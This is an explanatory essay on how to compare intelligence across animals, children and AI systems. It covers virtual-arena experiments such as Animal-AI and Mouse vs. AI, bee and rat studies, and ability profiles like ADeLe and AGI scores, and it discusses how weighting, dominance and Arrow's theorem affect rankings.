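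Buckner thinks the common complaint that machines need far more examples than people undercounts some human experience. An infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes seems to have seen one example. But at ten images a second, the infant gets 6,000 different views, and the brain may replay them many times during sleep. Buckner suggests that tens of thousands would be a fairer count. He does accept the figures for Go, where AlphaGo played more than 100 million games against itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life.

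People use shortcuts too. *ConceptARC at Scale* and the study of stated rules focus on machines' errors, but *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) examines people's wrong answers to ARC puzzles. The researchers used an AI model to help write programs that reproduced those answers, then compared them with programs for the intended rules. The programs for the wrong answers tended to be shorter, even after the researchers controlled for their procedure's tendency to shorten programs. People often seem to have settled on a simpler rule than the right one.

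Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two human-centred errors in judging language models. One is to infer that a model lacks an ability when it failed because of some other demand of the task. For example, Hu and Frank found in 2024 that several small models did badly when asked to judge whether sentences were grammatical, even though the probabilities they gave to the sentences showed that they could distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

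The other error is to dismiss a strategy because people wouldn't use it. On ConceptARC, Beger and colleagues counted some rules that worked as unintended, though not as incorrect, and an unfamiliar strategy can be perfectly good. Researchers can check by changing the puzzle so that the unfamiliar strategy and the intended one give different answers. In one puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude Sonnet 4 identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This worked on every grid in the puzzle because the shapes on top hid part of the one below. It would fail if the bottom shape were solid and the one above it were full of holes, but a solver who understood which shape was underneath would still answer correctly.

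## What happens when animals and AI systems face the same task?

Few researchers have given an animal and an AI system the same task, because doing so requires building a setting in which both can act. Most of these comparisons use a virtual arena, and many test small programs trained for the purpose rather than large language models.

### An arena built from animal experiments

Animal-AI is a simulated room with walls, ramps, boxes and coloured balls that stand for food. An agent receives the view from inside the room as pixels and can move forwards or backwards and turn. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes 300 tasks, each in three slightly different versions. Most come from animal research, including a virtual copy of the transparent cylinder task that ravens and chimpanzees mastered.

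In a 2019 competition, 60 teams had four months to train AI agents. They could build any practice rooms they liked, but the organisers kept the test tasks secret. Keeping the tasks secret follows animal research, where experimenters often count only an animal's first experience of a new set-up.

The table gives the share of tests passed in some of the categories. The "colour-follower" is a simple hand-written program that steers towards food-coloured pixels and away from harmful ones. The average covers the entries that beat the colour-follower overall.

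| Category | Colour-follower (%) | Average entry (%) | Best entry (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an arm of a Y-shaped maze | 72.5 | 76.3 | 88.4 |
| Radial mazes | 7.4 | 30.5 | 51.9 |
| Support and gravity | 40.7 | 30.6 | 44.4 |
| Detours around a barrier | 0 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Finding food that has gone out of sight | 0 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
| Tool use | 0.8 | 3.4 | 9.5 |

On support and gravity, the average entry did worse than the colour-follower. Crosby and colleagues watched the agents and found that many didn't recognise food in the upper half of their view, probably because they had trained mostly with food on the floor. This, rather than a poor grasp of physics, seems to explain the low scores.

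*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) puts human performance on these tests close to 100%. It also says that nematode worms can solve some of the easier tests and that only animals such as crows and chimpanzees have solved the hardest. But the animals had solved physical versions of the tasks, so this was not yet a direct comparison.

*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 agents from the competition on 40 of the tasks. On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents earned 34%. The two groups did not differ significantly on the two easiest of the ten levels, which covered fetching food in an open room and choosing between visible rewards. The children did better on the other eight, although both groups did badly on tool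 use. The children's average score was below the average pass mark, but at least six children passed each task, so none was impossible.

The children and AI agents had the same arena and scoring, and neither group had practised the test tasks. But the children got twice as long, to allow for slower reactions and for playing in a web browser. Only 59 of the 107 children with any data finished all 40 tasks, and those who gave up might have scored lower, which would have raised the children's average. Voudouris and colleagues then excluded children and agents that did badly on the easiest level. This removed 7 of the 59 children but 24 of the 54 agents, so it favoured the agents.

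The ten levels were meant to get steadily harder. The children's scores fell from level to level, although some of the fall could be tiredness, since every child took the levels in order. The agents' average scores didn't reliably follow that order. The agents did worse on simple obstacles at level 3 than on several later levels, and their scores changed sharply when the experimenters changed only the colours of the walls, floor and ceiling. The agents' ranking also depended on the tasks, as the runner-up in the full competition narrowly beat the winner on these 40.

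Two years later, Mecattaf and colleagues (2024) tested language models in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*. They let models that could process images control an agent, with no extra training. The models could complete tasks of this kind, but the children did better. This result is weak evidence about today's models, because GPT-6 Astra has since matched people on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues have also run newer agents on the 900 test configurations. One of them, Dreamer-v3, learns partly by practising inside its own model of the environment. However, the tasks have been public since the competition, so a high score now is less convincing evidence that an agent can cope with surprises.

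### Mice in a virtual field and a real maze

The Mouse vs. AI competition, held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, gave mice and AI agents the same task in a virtual world. In *Mouse vs. AI*, Schneider, Canzano and colleagues (2025) held each mouse's head still while it ran on a floating ball, whose movements steered it through a scene of trees, grass and shifting shadows. The mouse got a sip of water if it reached a grey object within five seconds. The AI agents received a single greyscale image at a time.

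The test measured how well mice and AI agents coped when fog or another disturbance degraded the view. Three expert mice provided the animal baseline, over six sessions of about 210 trials each. Schneider and colleagues report that the mice kept high success rates under difficult conditions, while the organisers' own baseline agents often failed.

The entrants did much better than those baselines. *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (Pham, Dao and colleagues, 2026) describes the winner, a small network that reached the target in 96.8% of trials on average and in 94% under its worst condition. A 24-layer network they also tried managed 81% and 51%. The paper compares the winner with other networks but not with the mice, so it doesn't establish whether the network outperformed them. A mouse counted as an expert once it succeeded in 70% of a session's trials. That is far below 94%, but it was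 only the minimum, and the experts may have done much better.

The training differed too. The mice trained only in clear conditions, whereas the agents could also practise in fog, according to the Mouse vs. AI training guide. Mice took about 13 sessions to become experts. If the early sessions were as long as the later ones, at roughly 20 minutes of activity, that is a little over four hours of practice. The winning agent trained for 1.75 million steps. Its images were also about 2.4 times as sharp as a mouse's eyesight, though the mice had three screens around them. The agent may well reach the target more often than the mice, however much practice each has had, but its winning score doesn't show which would cope better with fog on first meeting it.

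A second part of the competition tested how well the networks predicted activity recorded in the mice's visual cortex. A different network, with nearly 13 times as many parameters, did this best, although only slightly better than the one that won the foraging task. Doing well at the mouse's task is not the same as processing images as a mouse does.

In another experiment, mice and a learning program got similar scores in very different ways. In *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025), eight thirsty mice had to cross an arena to reach water while a robot chased them and blew air at any mouse it caught. The program did the same task in a simulation with matched speeds and, like the mice, could detect the robot only when it was in view. The mice got through uncaught 86% of the time and the program about 80%.

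The mice waited near the entrance, kept to the walls and visited 77% of the arena. The program took direct routes, often close to the robot, and visited 21%. Han and colleagues describe this as a lack of self-preservation instinct. A simpler explanation is that the program gained one point for reaching the goal and lost one for a puff of air, so a risky shortcut could be worth taking. A mouse, by contrast, can't know that the robot won't eat it. When Han and colleagues changed the training so that bad encounters counted 200 times as much, the program explored more and kept closer to the walls. It waited at the entrance only after a further change that penalised uncertainty. The original difference therefore reflects what each side stood to lose more than it reflects skill.

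### Bees, rats and image classifiers

Guille Costa compared honeybees with image classifiers during an internship at Open Philanthropy. The task was few-shot classification, sorting new pictures into categories after seeing only a few examples of each. Bees can do this when rewarded with sugar water. In a 1996 experiment, bees that had learned to pick symmetrical patterns also picked symmetrical patterns they had never seen.

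Costa compared published results for bees and classifiers on the same type of task, though with different pictures. He judged their accuracy to be broadly similar and estimated that the classifiers used about 1,000 times less computation than the bees.

Costa wanted the ratio to help forecast when an AI system could have an impact like the Industrial Revolution's. If engineers could beat the human brain's efficiency by the same factor, such a system would need about 10¹² calculations per second, instead of the 10¹⁵ in Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Costa shifted only slightly towards dates earlier than Cotra's median of 2050.

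Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment research, objected that the classifier does only one task, while a bee's brain also handles flying, navigating and finding flowers. A specialised program should need less computation than an animal that evolved to do many things. Shah guessed that allowing for this would shrink the classifiers' advantage by a factor of about 50, from 1,000 to 20, but no measurement supports that guess. The figure of 1,000 is also uncertain, because it depends on estimating how many calculations per second a bee's brain performs. Carlsmith's synapse-based range for the human brain spans a factor of 10,000, and a similar uncertainty for bees would be enough to erase the classifiers' advantage.

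Popular Science's *Rats beat AI at recognizing obscured objects* describes a comparison by researchers at SISSA, a research institute in Italy. They used treats to train rats to recognise objects on a screen, then gave an image-recognition network the same pictures, degraded to match a rat's eyesight. The network's first layer was enough to match the rats when an object was in its normal position. The network needed more layers when the object was rotated or resized, and it struggled when something partly covered the object. It did eventually catch up, despite the headline. The rats' advantage was that they needed less processing, the measure on which Costa's bees lost.

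### Does evolution count as training?

The mice in Han's arena avoided the robot after a single puff of air, while the program needed several. Han and colleagues call this difference natural, because mice inherit a fear of predators from millions of years of evolution and the program starts with nothing. The mice learn faster if only experience in the arena counts, but they have had vastly more practice than any program if their ancestors' experience counts too.

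Comparisons of "few-shot" learning have the same problem. Before a classifier gets its few examples, its developers have usually trained it on a large collection of other labelled pictures. A bee gets its few examples after days or weeks of flying, and after more than 100 million years of bee evolution. If we count only the examples in the test, the two seem to need about the same amount of experience. If we count everything each individual has seen, the bee probably needs less. If we also count the experience of the bee's ancestors, the classifier needs far less.

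Evolution differs from ordinary training because a bee inherits DNA rather than its ancestors' memories. The honeybee genome has about 225 million letters, each with four possible values, or two bits, so it can hold at most about 56 megabytes, and much of that has to specify wings, guts and venom. Evolution can pass on the layout of a brain and a readiness to learn certain things, but not a store of flower pictures.

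In this respect, evolution looks more like an engineer trying out designs than a network's training run. But then the comparison should also count the engineer's trials on the AI side. Before settling on their small network, Pham and colleagues tried one design that never learned the task, several that broke down in unfamiliar conditions, and others with added memory that were unstable. The final network's 1.75 million steps include neither that effort nor the decades of research that produced the learning method.

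Which total to use depends on the purpose. Somebody buying a warehouse robot mostly cares how many accidents it will have before it learns to avoid a new hazard, and the mouse does very well by that measure. Somebody asking how few resources it takes to produce an ability from scratch should count everything, including evolution, and a few hours on a graphics processor is very little compared with the evolution of mammals. Chollet's definition of intelligence divides by built-in knowledge as well as experience, so applying it requires an estimate of built-in knowledge, but the definition doesn't provide one for animals.

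### Is AI smarter than a cat?

In 2024, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and then a senior researcher at Meta, wrote that before worrying about controlling superhuman AI, people needed "a hint of a design" for a system smarter than a house cat. He explained to the Wall Street Journal that a cat has a mental model of the physical world, lasting memory, some ability to reason and a capacity for planning, as Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* relays. LeCun, now executive chairman of AMI Labs, still holds largely the same view. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he told an audience in April 2026 that language models fool people into thinking they are smart because they handle language well.

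Claims that current AI models lack reasoning, planning or memory can be tested, and the results are now mixed. The invariant subspace counterexample passed a proof checker, which fluent language alone couldn't have achieved, so it is hard to maintain that current models can't reason. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play on the ARC-AGI-3 games also casts doubt on planning as a weakness. Memory depends partly on the software around a model, as ARC Prize's adapter showed.

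LeCun's claim is better supported for the physical world. Cats did about as well as great apes on the real cylinder task, while the best agent of 2019 passed only 31% of Animal-AI's detours. More recently, simulated robots attempted household chores in the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge. BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks them by the share of each chore's sub-goals they achieve, so robots get partial credit for unfinished chores. The winning team reported a score of 26%. The field changes quickly, so that score may not apply to robots of late 2026, which would need their own test.

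Robotics benchmarks mostly measure progress towards human housework, which cats can't do, so even a perfect score wouldn't settle the comparison with cats. A fairer test of LeCun's point would put a robot and a cat in an unfamiliar room, with food behind a transparent barrier or on a high shelf, and record how often each succeeds on the first attempt and how many attempts it needs to improve. This part of the claim is useful because an engineer's robot could lose that contest today and win it next year.

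No experiment can establish whether an AI model is smarter than a cat overall, because the model is better at mathematics, the cat is better at landing on a shelf, and no experiment can determine how to weigh one ability against the other. Language models also learned to prove theorems before anyone had built a robot with a cat's agility, so at least some abstract abilities can develop before physical ones. This counts against a reply LeCun could make, that other abilities build on a grasp of the physical world, so a system without it can't really rank above a cat. That reply would put abilities in a fixed order, like the grades Macphail described for animals.

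## Can profiles of abilities replace a single ranking?

To decide whether a cat or a language model is smarter overall, someone has to weigh agility against mathematics. A profile avoids this by scoring each ability separately and never adding up the scores. Several research groups published profiles for AI systems in 2025 and 2026, partly because an average score gives users little idea of where a model will fail.

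*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with the high jump. If an athlete has succeeded in 85% of her attempts, we can't predict much without knowing how high the bars were. If we know that she can clear two metres, we can predict that she will clear 1.8 metres and fail at three. To describe a mind this way, researchers need tasks that test each ability and a way to measure how much of that ability each task demands.

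### How ADeLe measures an ability

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", is the most detailed attempt so far. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues released it in a March 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026.

The researchers wrote 18 rubrics for rating questions before any model answers them. Each rubric describes how much of one thing a question demands, from level 0 (none) to level 5 and above. Eleven rubrics cover thinking skills, such as logical reasoning and working out what other people believe. Five cover branches of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, both of which can make a question harder without requiring more skill or knowledge. For example, a question with ten easy additions requires the same arithmetic as a question with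 one, but someone who gets each addition right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

A question can require a lot of one ability and none of another. In a standard test of social understanding, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question might be level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

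OpenAI's GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. To check them, five people rated a sample and settled their disagreements. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with theirs. Using a language model to rate questions for language models may seem circular. Prunty and colleagues, who use the same approach, offer what they call a partial answer, which is that the rater only applies rubrics that people wrote. GPT-4o might still overlook something that makes a question hard, but its agreement with people suggests such mistakes are not very common.

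Next, the researchers give all the questions to a model and plot its success rate against the level of one demand. A biology question may also require difficult logic, which would distort the results, so at each level they keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher. They fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates and define the model's ability as the demand level at which its success rate falls to one half.

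Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, has an ability score of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences and got about 62% of the relevant questions right. Repeating the 699 level-5 questions 500 times would make the test harder and bring the model's average below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability score would stay the same.

The Epoch Capabilities Index also uses an S-shaped curve, but it estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the scores of many models, so adding new models can change the old ones' positions. ADeLe takes difficulty from the rubrics and needs only one model's answers to produce that model's profile. It can also measure an ability that every model has. The ADeLe Team points out that factor analysis misses such abilities, because an ability that all models share equally can't explain differences between them.

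Scores above 5 are less reliable because they depend partly on an assumption about harder questions that the test doesn't include. On some scales, some models still got more than half of the level-5 questions right, so the researchers had to extend the curve beyond their data. They assumed that success falls to zero at level 20 and gave this assumed point half of the total weight when they fit the curve.

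### Predicting success on new questions

A profile should let us predict failures. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same four scales. The model will probably fail because the question requires a level of 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2.

Zhou and colleagues tested prediction slightly differently on 15 models. For each model, they trained a small program to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer correctly. They also gave the program a 19th rating, for how hard the answer is to guess. They compared this program with one that used a numerical summary of the words in the question, and with a language model they had trained to make the same predictions from the full text.

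The table shows how often each method predicted a higher chance of success for a question the model got right than for one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

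The ratings matched the trained language model on familiar tasks, and the program that used them took four seconds to train instead of 300 hours. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the ratings were clearly better, which matters more to someone who wants to use a model for something new.

These results support the ratings more directly than the profiles, because the program was trained on the ratings and the model's answers, not on the 18 ability scores. The program may also need fewer ratings, since Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) report in material accompanying the *Nature* version that six of the 19 predicted success almost as well as the full set. Even a program given only information about how unusual, long and guessable each question was did fairly well, although none of those is a thinking skill or a branch of knowledge.

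The profiles still show how models differ. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models that reason at length before answering did better at logic, quantities and picking out relevant information. They also did better on questions about other people's beliefs, though only about 300 questions tested this. Some small reasoning models gained on these scales while remaining weak on knowledge, so no single order of the 15 models fits every scale. The ADeLe Team also thinks profiles can help settle whether AI can reason. Its answer is that each model can reason up to a level specified in its profile.

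The ratings also showed that many benchmarks measure something other than what their designers intended. The ADeLe Team checked 14 benchmarks and gave them validity scores between 0% and 40%, with nine at 0%. One set of civil service exam questions, for example, was meant to test logical reasoning but also required a lot of knowledge. A profile that only lists benchmark scores under headings such as "reasoning" may therefore have the wrong headings.

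The published profiles are already old. The best of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1, which got 84% of the questions right. The leading models of late 2026 are far stronger, so most of these questions are probably too easy for them. Zhou and colleagues propose adding a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10.

### Which profiles need a human yardstick?

The ADeLe Team expects the abilities it measures to exist to some degree in people, animals and machines, and its list of thinking skills draws partly on research on animal minds. But so far the team has tested only language models, with written questions. A bee would score zero because it cannot read the questions.

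Translating the questions into tasks for bees wouldn't be enough, because the levels themselves refer to people. A question is at level *l* if a random group of 10^*l* people would have a better than 95% chance of including someone who could answer it. If a share *q* of people can answer it, the chance that a group of *n* includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

For this to reach 95%, about 26% of people must be able to answer a level-1 question, 3% a level-2 question and 0.3% a level-3 question. After that, the share falls tenfold with each level. In practice, the rubrics describe the levels in words, and nobody tests 100,000 people to confirm that a question is at level 5.

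This gives the 18 scales something like a common unit, since level 4 in logic and level 4 in social understanding should be equally rare among people. But the unit doesn't suit other animals. Dolphins can identify objects by echolocation in ways that no group of unaided people could match, so that task would have no level. Nearly every adult can reach around a transparent barrier, so the cylinder task would be at the bottom of the scale, although it separates ravens from many other birds.

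*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses people as the standard more openly. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as that of an educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of research on human test scores, and gives each up to 10 points. In October 2025, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. These scores are now historical, but they are useful for studying how such a total behaves. Points for each ability stop at the level of an educated adult, so a model that proves famous conjectures can't earn more for mathematics than GPT-5, which already had all ten points.

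Google DeepMind's version, described in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), has ten faculties. Eight are perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Shane Legg, who proposed the universal intelligence formula with Hutter in 2007, co-wrote the paper.

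Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same secret tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system's score on each faculty is the percentage of people it outperforms. They give three example profiles, but all are of hypothetical systems, and they report no test results.

Scoring a system by the percentage of people it outperforms is easy to understand but can mislead. Well under half of people would beat the median on all ten faculties, so a system that does so is less average than it may sound. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do it, but the real share would be larger because people who are good at one tend to be good at others. A system that barely beats everyone in the sample also gets the same 100% as one that is far better.

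Prunty and colleagues designed their August 2026 profiles for employers. The profiles include 18 abilities in four groups, covering memory, control of attention and planning, understanding objects and space, and social communication. The levels are again based on people. Most adults should be able to meet a level-1 demand, and only a small minority a level-5 demand. The researchers profiled six AI systems and asked 410 employees in six fields how much each ability matters in their work. The AI systems' scores varied more between abilities than between model families. Different kinds of work relied on a similar core of abilities.

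The "cognition spaces" of Solé and colleagues are the exception. Their map of systems without brains has three axes (spatial, computational and developmental complexity), and none of them uses human ability as the standard. The map includes bacteria, slime moulds, the immune system and xenobots, which are small moving bodies that researchers build from frog cells.

Much of this map is empty. Solé and colleagues suggest that evolution has tried only some designs, that physical limits rule out others, and that current laboratory methods favour familiar materials. The size of an empty region can't support these explanations, because the space isn't metric. Stretching an axis could make a gap look larger without changing the order of the systems. A missing combination, such as high computational complexity with low developmental complexity, would be stronger evidence, because stretching the axes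 wouldn't fill that corner.

| Profile | Dimensions | What sets the scale | Systems placed on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe | 18 | How rare a correct answer is among people | 15 language models |
| AGI score | 10 | A well-educated adult | GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
| DeepMind's faculties | 10 | The share of adults a system beats | Hypothetical examples |
| Workplace profiles | 18 | Roughly how many people could meet a demand | Six AI systems |
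| Solé's map of life without brains | 3 | Position relative to other systems | Cells, simple organisms and engineered tissue |

A scale based on human abilities makes sense for deciding whether software can do a person's job, but it would probably put both a bee and an amoeba at or near zero on everything. The map by Solé and colleagues could show more of the difference between an amoeba and a slime mould, but it has no test scores for predicting what either will do.

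### Turning a profile back into one number

People who have a profile often want a total anyway. An employer can hire only one system, and a headline has room for one score. Suppose that system A scores 9 on the first ability and 2 on the second, or (9, 2), while system B scores (5, 5). If the first ability has a weight of *w* and the second has the rest, A's total is

9*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 7*w*

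B's total is 5 whatever the weights are. A is ahead only if 2 + 7*w* is more than 5, so *w* has to be more than 3/7, or about 43%. With equal weights, A leads by 5.5 to 5.

If only the order of the scores on each ability is meaningful, the square roots of the scores are just as valid. A then has scores of 3 and 1.41, with an average of 2.21, while B has 2.24 on both and so has the higher average. For A to win on this scale, the first ability needs more than about 52% of the weight. A weight of 50% is enough for A to win on the original scale but not on this one, so anyone who chooses weights also has to specify the scale.

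Even when the scores have a true zero, the choice of units can change the ranking. If the tester doubles every score on the second ability, as when converting from a longer unit to a shorter one, A goes from (9, 2) to (9, 4) and B goes from (5, 5) to (5, 10). With equal weights, B now leads by 7.5 to 6.5. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them avoids this problem. In the original units, A's product is 18 and B's is 25, and doubling the second score doubles both products, so B stays ahead. But multiplication favours balanced systems, and a single zero makes the whole product zero.

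This choice affects the AGI score. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that under equal weighting a system could earn nine of its ten points for speed while being unable to store any new memories. Such a system would probably lack general intelligence, however many points it earned elsewhere.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, makes a similar objection and offers a family of averages that penalise weaknesses to different degrees. For *n* scores *s*, the average is

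((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. When *p* is 0.5, it averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores and takes the *n*th root. When *p* is a very large negative number, only the weakest ability matters. B scores 5 for every value of *p* because its two scores are equal. A falls from 5.5 with the ordinary average to 4.9 with square roots, 4.2 with the geometric mean, and 2 when only the weakest ability matters.

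In Fourati's calculations, the square-root version gives GPT-4 a score of 16% and GPT-5 a score of 50%. The geometric mean gives them 0% and 16%. GPT-5's geometric mean would also be 0%, since it scored zero for storing memories, but Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. The result depends heavily on that number. Replacing the zero with 1% instead would raise GPT-5's score to about 39%.

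Fourati then combines the results for values of *p* between −1 and 1 into one score, which is 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 10–18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and he notes that 24% is closer to those results than 58%, his figure for GPT-5's ordinary average. This is weak support for the combined score, because the puzzles test a much narrower set of abilities and the two percentages need not match. Fourati's argument about essential abilities is more convincing, but it doesn't establish whether AI was 57%, 24% or 0% of the way to general intelligence in 2025, because each figure depends on how far a strength can make up for a weakness.

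The scores in a profile often have the same problem, because they combine narrower scores. GPT-5's 60% for hearing came from full marks for recognising speech, 67% for its own voice, and zero for phonetics, rhythm and musical judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues gave speech recognition four times the weight of rhythm. Equal weights would have produced a score of 33%.

Prunty and colleagues have better grounds for their weights, because they ask people who do the work. If memory matters little in a job, it can reasonably count for little in choosing a system for that job. But an average can still hide a disqualifying weakness. If A's stronger ability gets 70% of the weight for a job, A beats B by 6.9 to 5, but A is still the wrong choice if nobody can do that job with a score below 3 on the other ability. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their weights don't test for such minimums, and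 they recommend using the results only to decide which systems to try out. Conversely, in safety decisions, a low average can hide one dangerous ability.

### Dominance

The order of two systems doesn't depend on any of these choices if one dominates the other, meaning that it scores at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one. If system C scores (6, 6) and system B scores (5, 5), no set of positive weights can put B ahead, because C scores higher on both abilities. Taking square roots can't reverse the order either, since the square root of 6 is larger than the square root of 5. The same is true of any other rescaling that keeps the order of scores on each ability, as long as it is applied to both systems.

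GPT-5 dominated GPT-4 in this sense. It was ahead on seven of the ten abilities in the AGI score and level on the other three, which were storing memories, retrieving them and speed. A broad score can hide a decline in a narrower skill, but GPT-5 was also ahead on 18 of the 47 narrower scores from Hendrycks and colleagues and level on the other 29. Because of this dominance, GPT-5 never falls behind GPT-4 in Fourati's calculations, whatever the value of *p*. Dominance establishes only the order of the two models, and the size of GPT-5's lead changes a great deal with *p*.

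Dominance is less common among competitors. Fourati lists the scores of four models from late 2025 on 17 benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro beat its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on all 17. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 16, but lost on a test of fixing software, where it scored 76.2% and GPT-5.1 scored 76.3%. That test has 500 problems, so a gap equal to half a problem was enough to prevent dominance. It was also the only test on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat Gemini 3 Pro, by one percentage point. The two Gemini models are the only one of the six possible pairs in which one model dominates the other.

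Such tiny gaps may be due to luck, but a rule that ignores every gap of up to one point can contradict itself. Suppose a model had ten new versions, each one point worse at mathematics than the last and five points better at writing. The rule would rank every version above the one before it, which implies that the last ranks above the original. But the last version would be ten points worse at mathematics than the original, so the rule couldn't rank those two directly. A better approach is to estimate how uncertain each score is and claim dominance only when the evidence supports it on every ability.

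The more abilities a profile lists, the less likely it is that one system dominates another by leading on all of them. Suppose two systems are unrelated, so that each ability is like a coin toss between them. The chance that one of them wins every toss is 2 × (1/2)^*n* for *n* abilities. This is 50% for two abilities, 0.2% for ten, and less than one in 100,000 for 18. Dominance is much more likely between successive models from one company, because the new one usually keeps the old one's abilities. It is less likely between distant systems, because each tends to have at least one ability that the other lacks completely, such as a bee's ability to fly home or a language model's ability to prove theorems. Once each system leads on at least one ability, adding more tests can't make either dominant.

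A tester can create dominance by leaving abilities out. Almost any language model would dominate a bee on ADeLe's written questions, because the bee would score zero on all of them, but the bee would dominate the model on a list of flying, smelling and navigating. Dominance does not depend on the weights or the scale, but it does depend on which abilities are listed. It also needs the same fair tests as any other comparison.

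### Benchmarks as voters

A tester can combine tests by averaging the models' scores, or by ranking the models on each test and combining the rankings. Combining rankings avoids adding points from different scales. Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt study both approaches in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024). They compare a collection of tests to an election in which the tests are the voters and the models are the candidates.

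In the early 1950s the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no rule for turning voters' rankings into an overall ranking can always meet three modest conditions. If every voter prefers X to Y, X must rank above Y. The order of X and Y must depend only on how the voters rank those two. No single voter may decide the whole ranking. If tests are the voters and models are the candidates, the first condition is close to dominance, because it requires a model that beats another on every test to rank above it.

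A small example shows what can go wrong with the second condition. Suppose model X beats model Y on three tests, and Y beats X on two. X's average rank is 1.4 and Y's is 1.6, so X leads. Then model Z is added, and it comes last on the three tests X won and between Y and X on the other two. X's average rank worsens to 1.8, while Y's stays at 1.6. Y now leads, although neither X nor Y has changed and Z is worse than Y on every test.

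Zhang and Hardt studied seven collections of tests that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. For each collection, they measured how much the order of the models varied from test to test and how far the overall ranking could shift after changes that should be irrelevant, such as adding weaker models or altering a test's scores without changing the models' order on that test. The more the order varied between tests, the less stable the overall ranking was.

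This result fits the example of A and B. The weights don't matter if every test produces the same order, but if the tests disagree, a small change in weights or scoring can change the overall ranking. A designer can make a ranking more stable by choosing tests that agree with one another, but such tests add little new information and cover fewer kinds of ability. Zhang and Hardt studied only machine learning models. Tests suited to comparing bees, ravens and language models would probably disagree far more, so their overall ranking would be even less stable.

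### Comparing without a common unit

Two things are incommensurable if no common unit measures them both, and incomparable if no comparison between them holds. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that incommensurable things can still be comparable. If she is right, we may be able to compare two systems even when neither dominates the other and their abilities have no common unit.

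Her best-known example concerns creativity. No unit measures the creativity of both composers and painters, and it is hard to say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. But Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad painter, so we can sometimes compare a composer with a painter without a shared unit.

Chang then imagines a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, that runs from Talentlessi to Michelangelo. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi. She finds it implausible that one small improvement in painting could make a comparable pair incomparable, so she infers that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. Yet the two aren't equally creative, because a slightly more creative Mozart wouldn't necessarily be more creative than Michelangelo. Chang concludes that there is a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equal, which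 she calls being "on a par".

The argument's weak point is that similar reasoning would make a single grain of sand a heap, since removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something that isn't one. The philosopher John Broome thinks hard comparisons are often vague in a similar way, so that it may be indeterminate which of two things is better, and no fourth relation is needed. Chang replies that we can settle an unclear case of a heap by deciding where to draw the line, whereas simply deciding that Mozart was more creative would leave open whether he was. This dispute is unresolved, but the comparison with Talentlessi doesn't depend on it and is enough to show that a missing unit doesn't always prevent a ranking.

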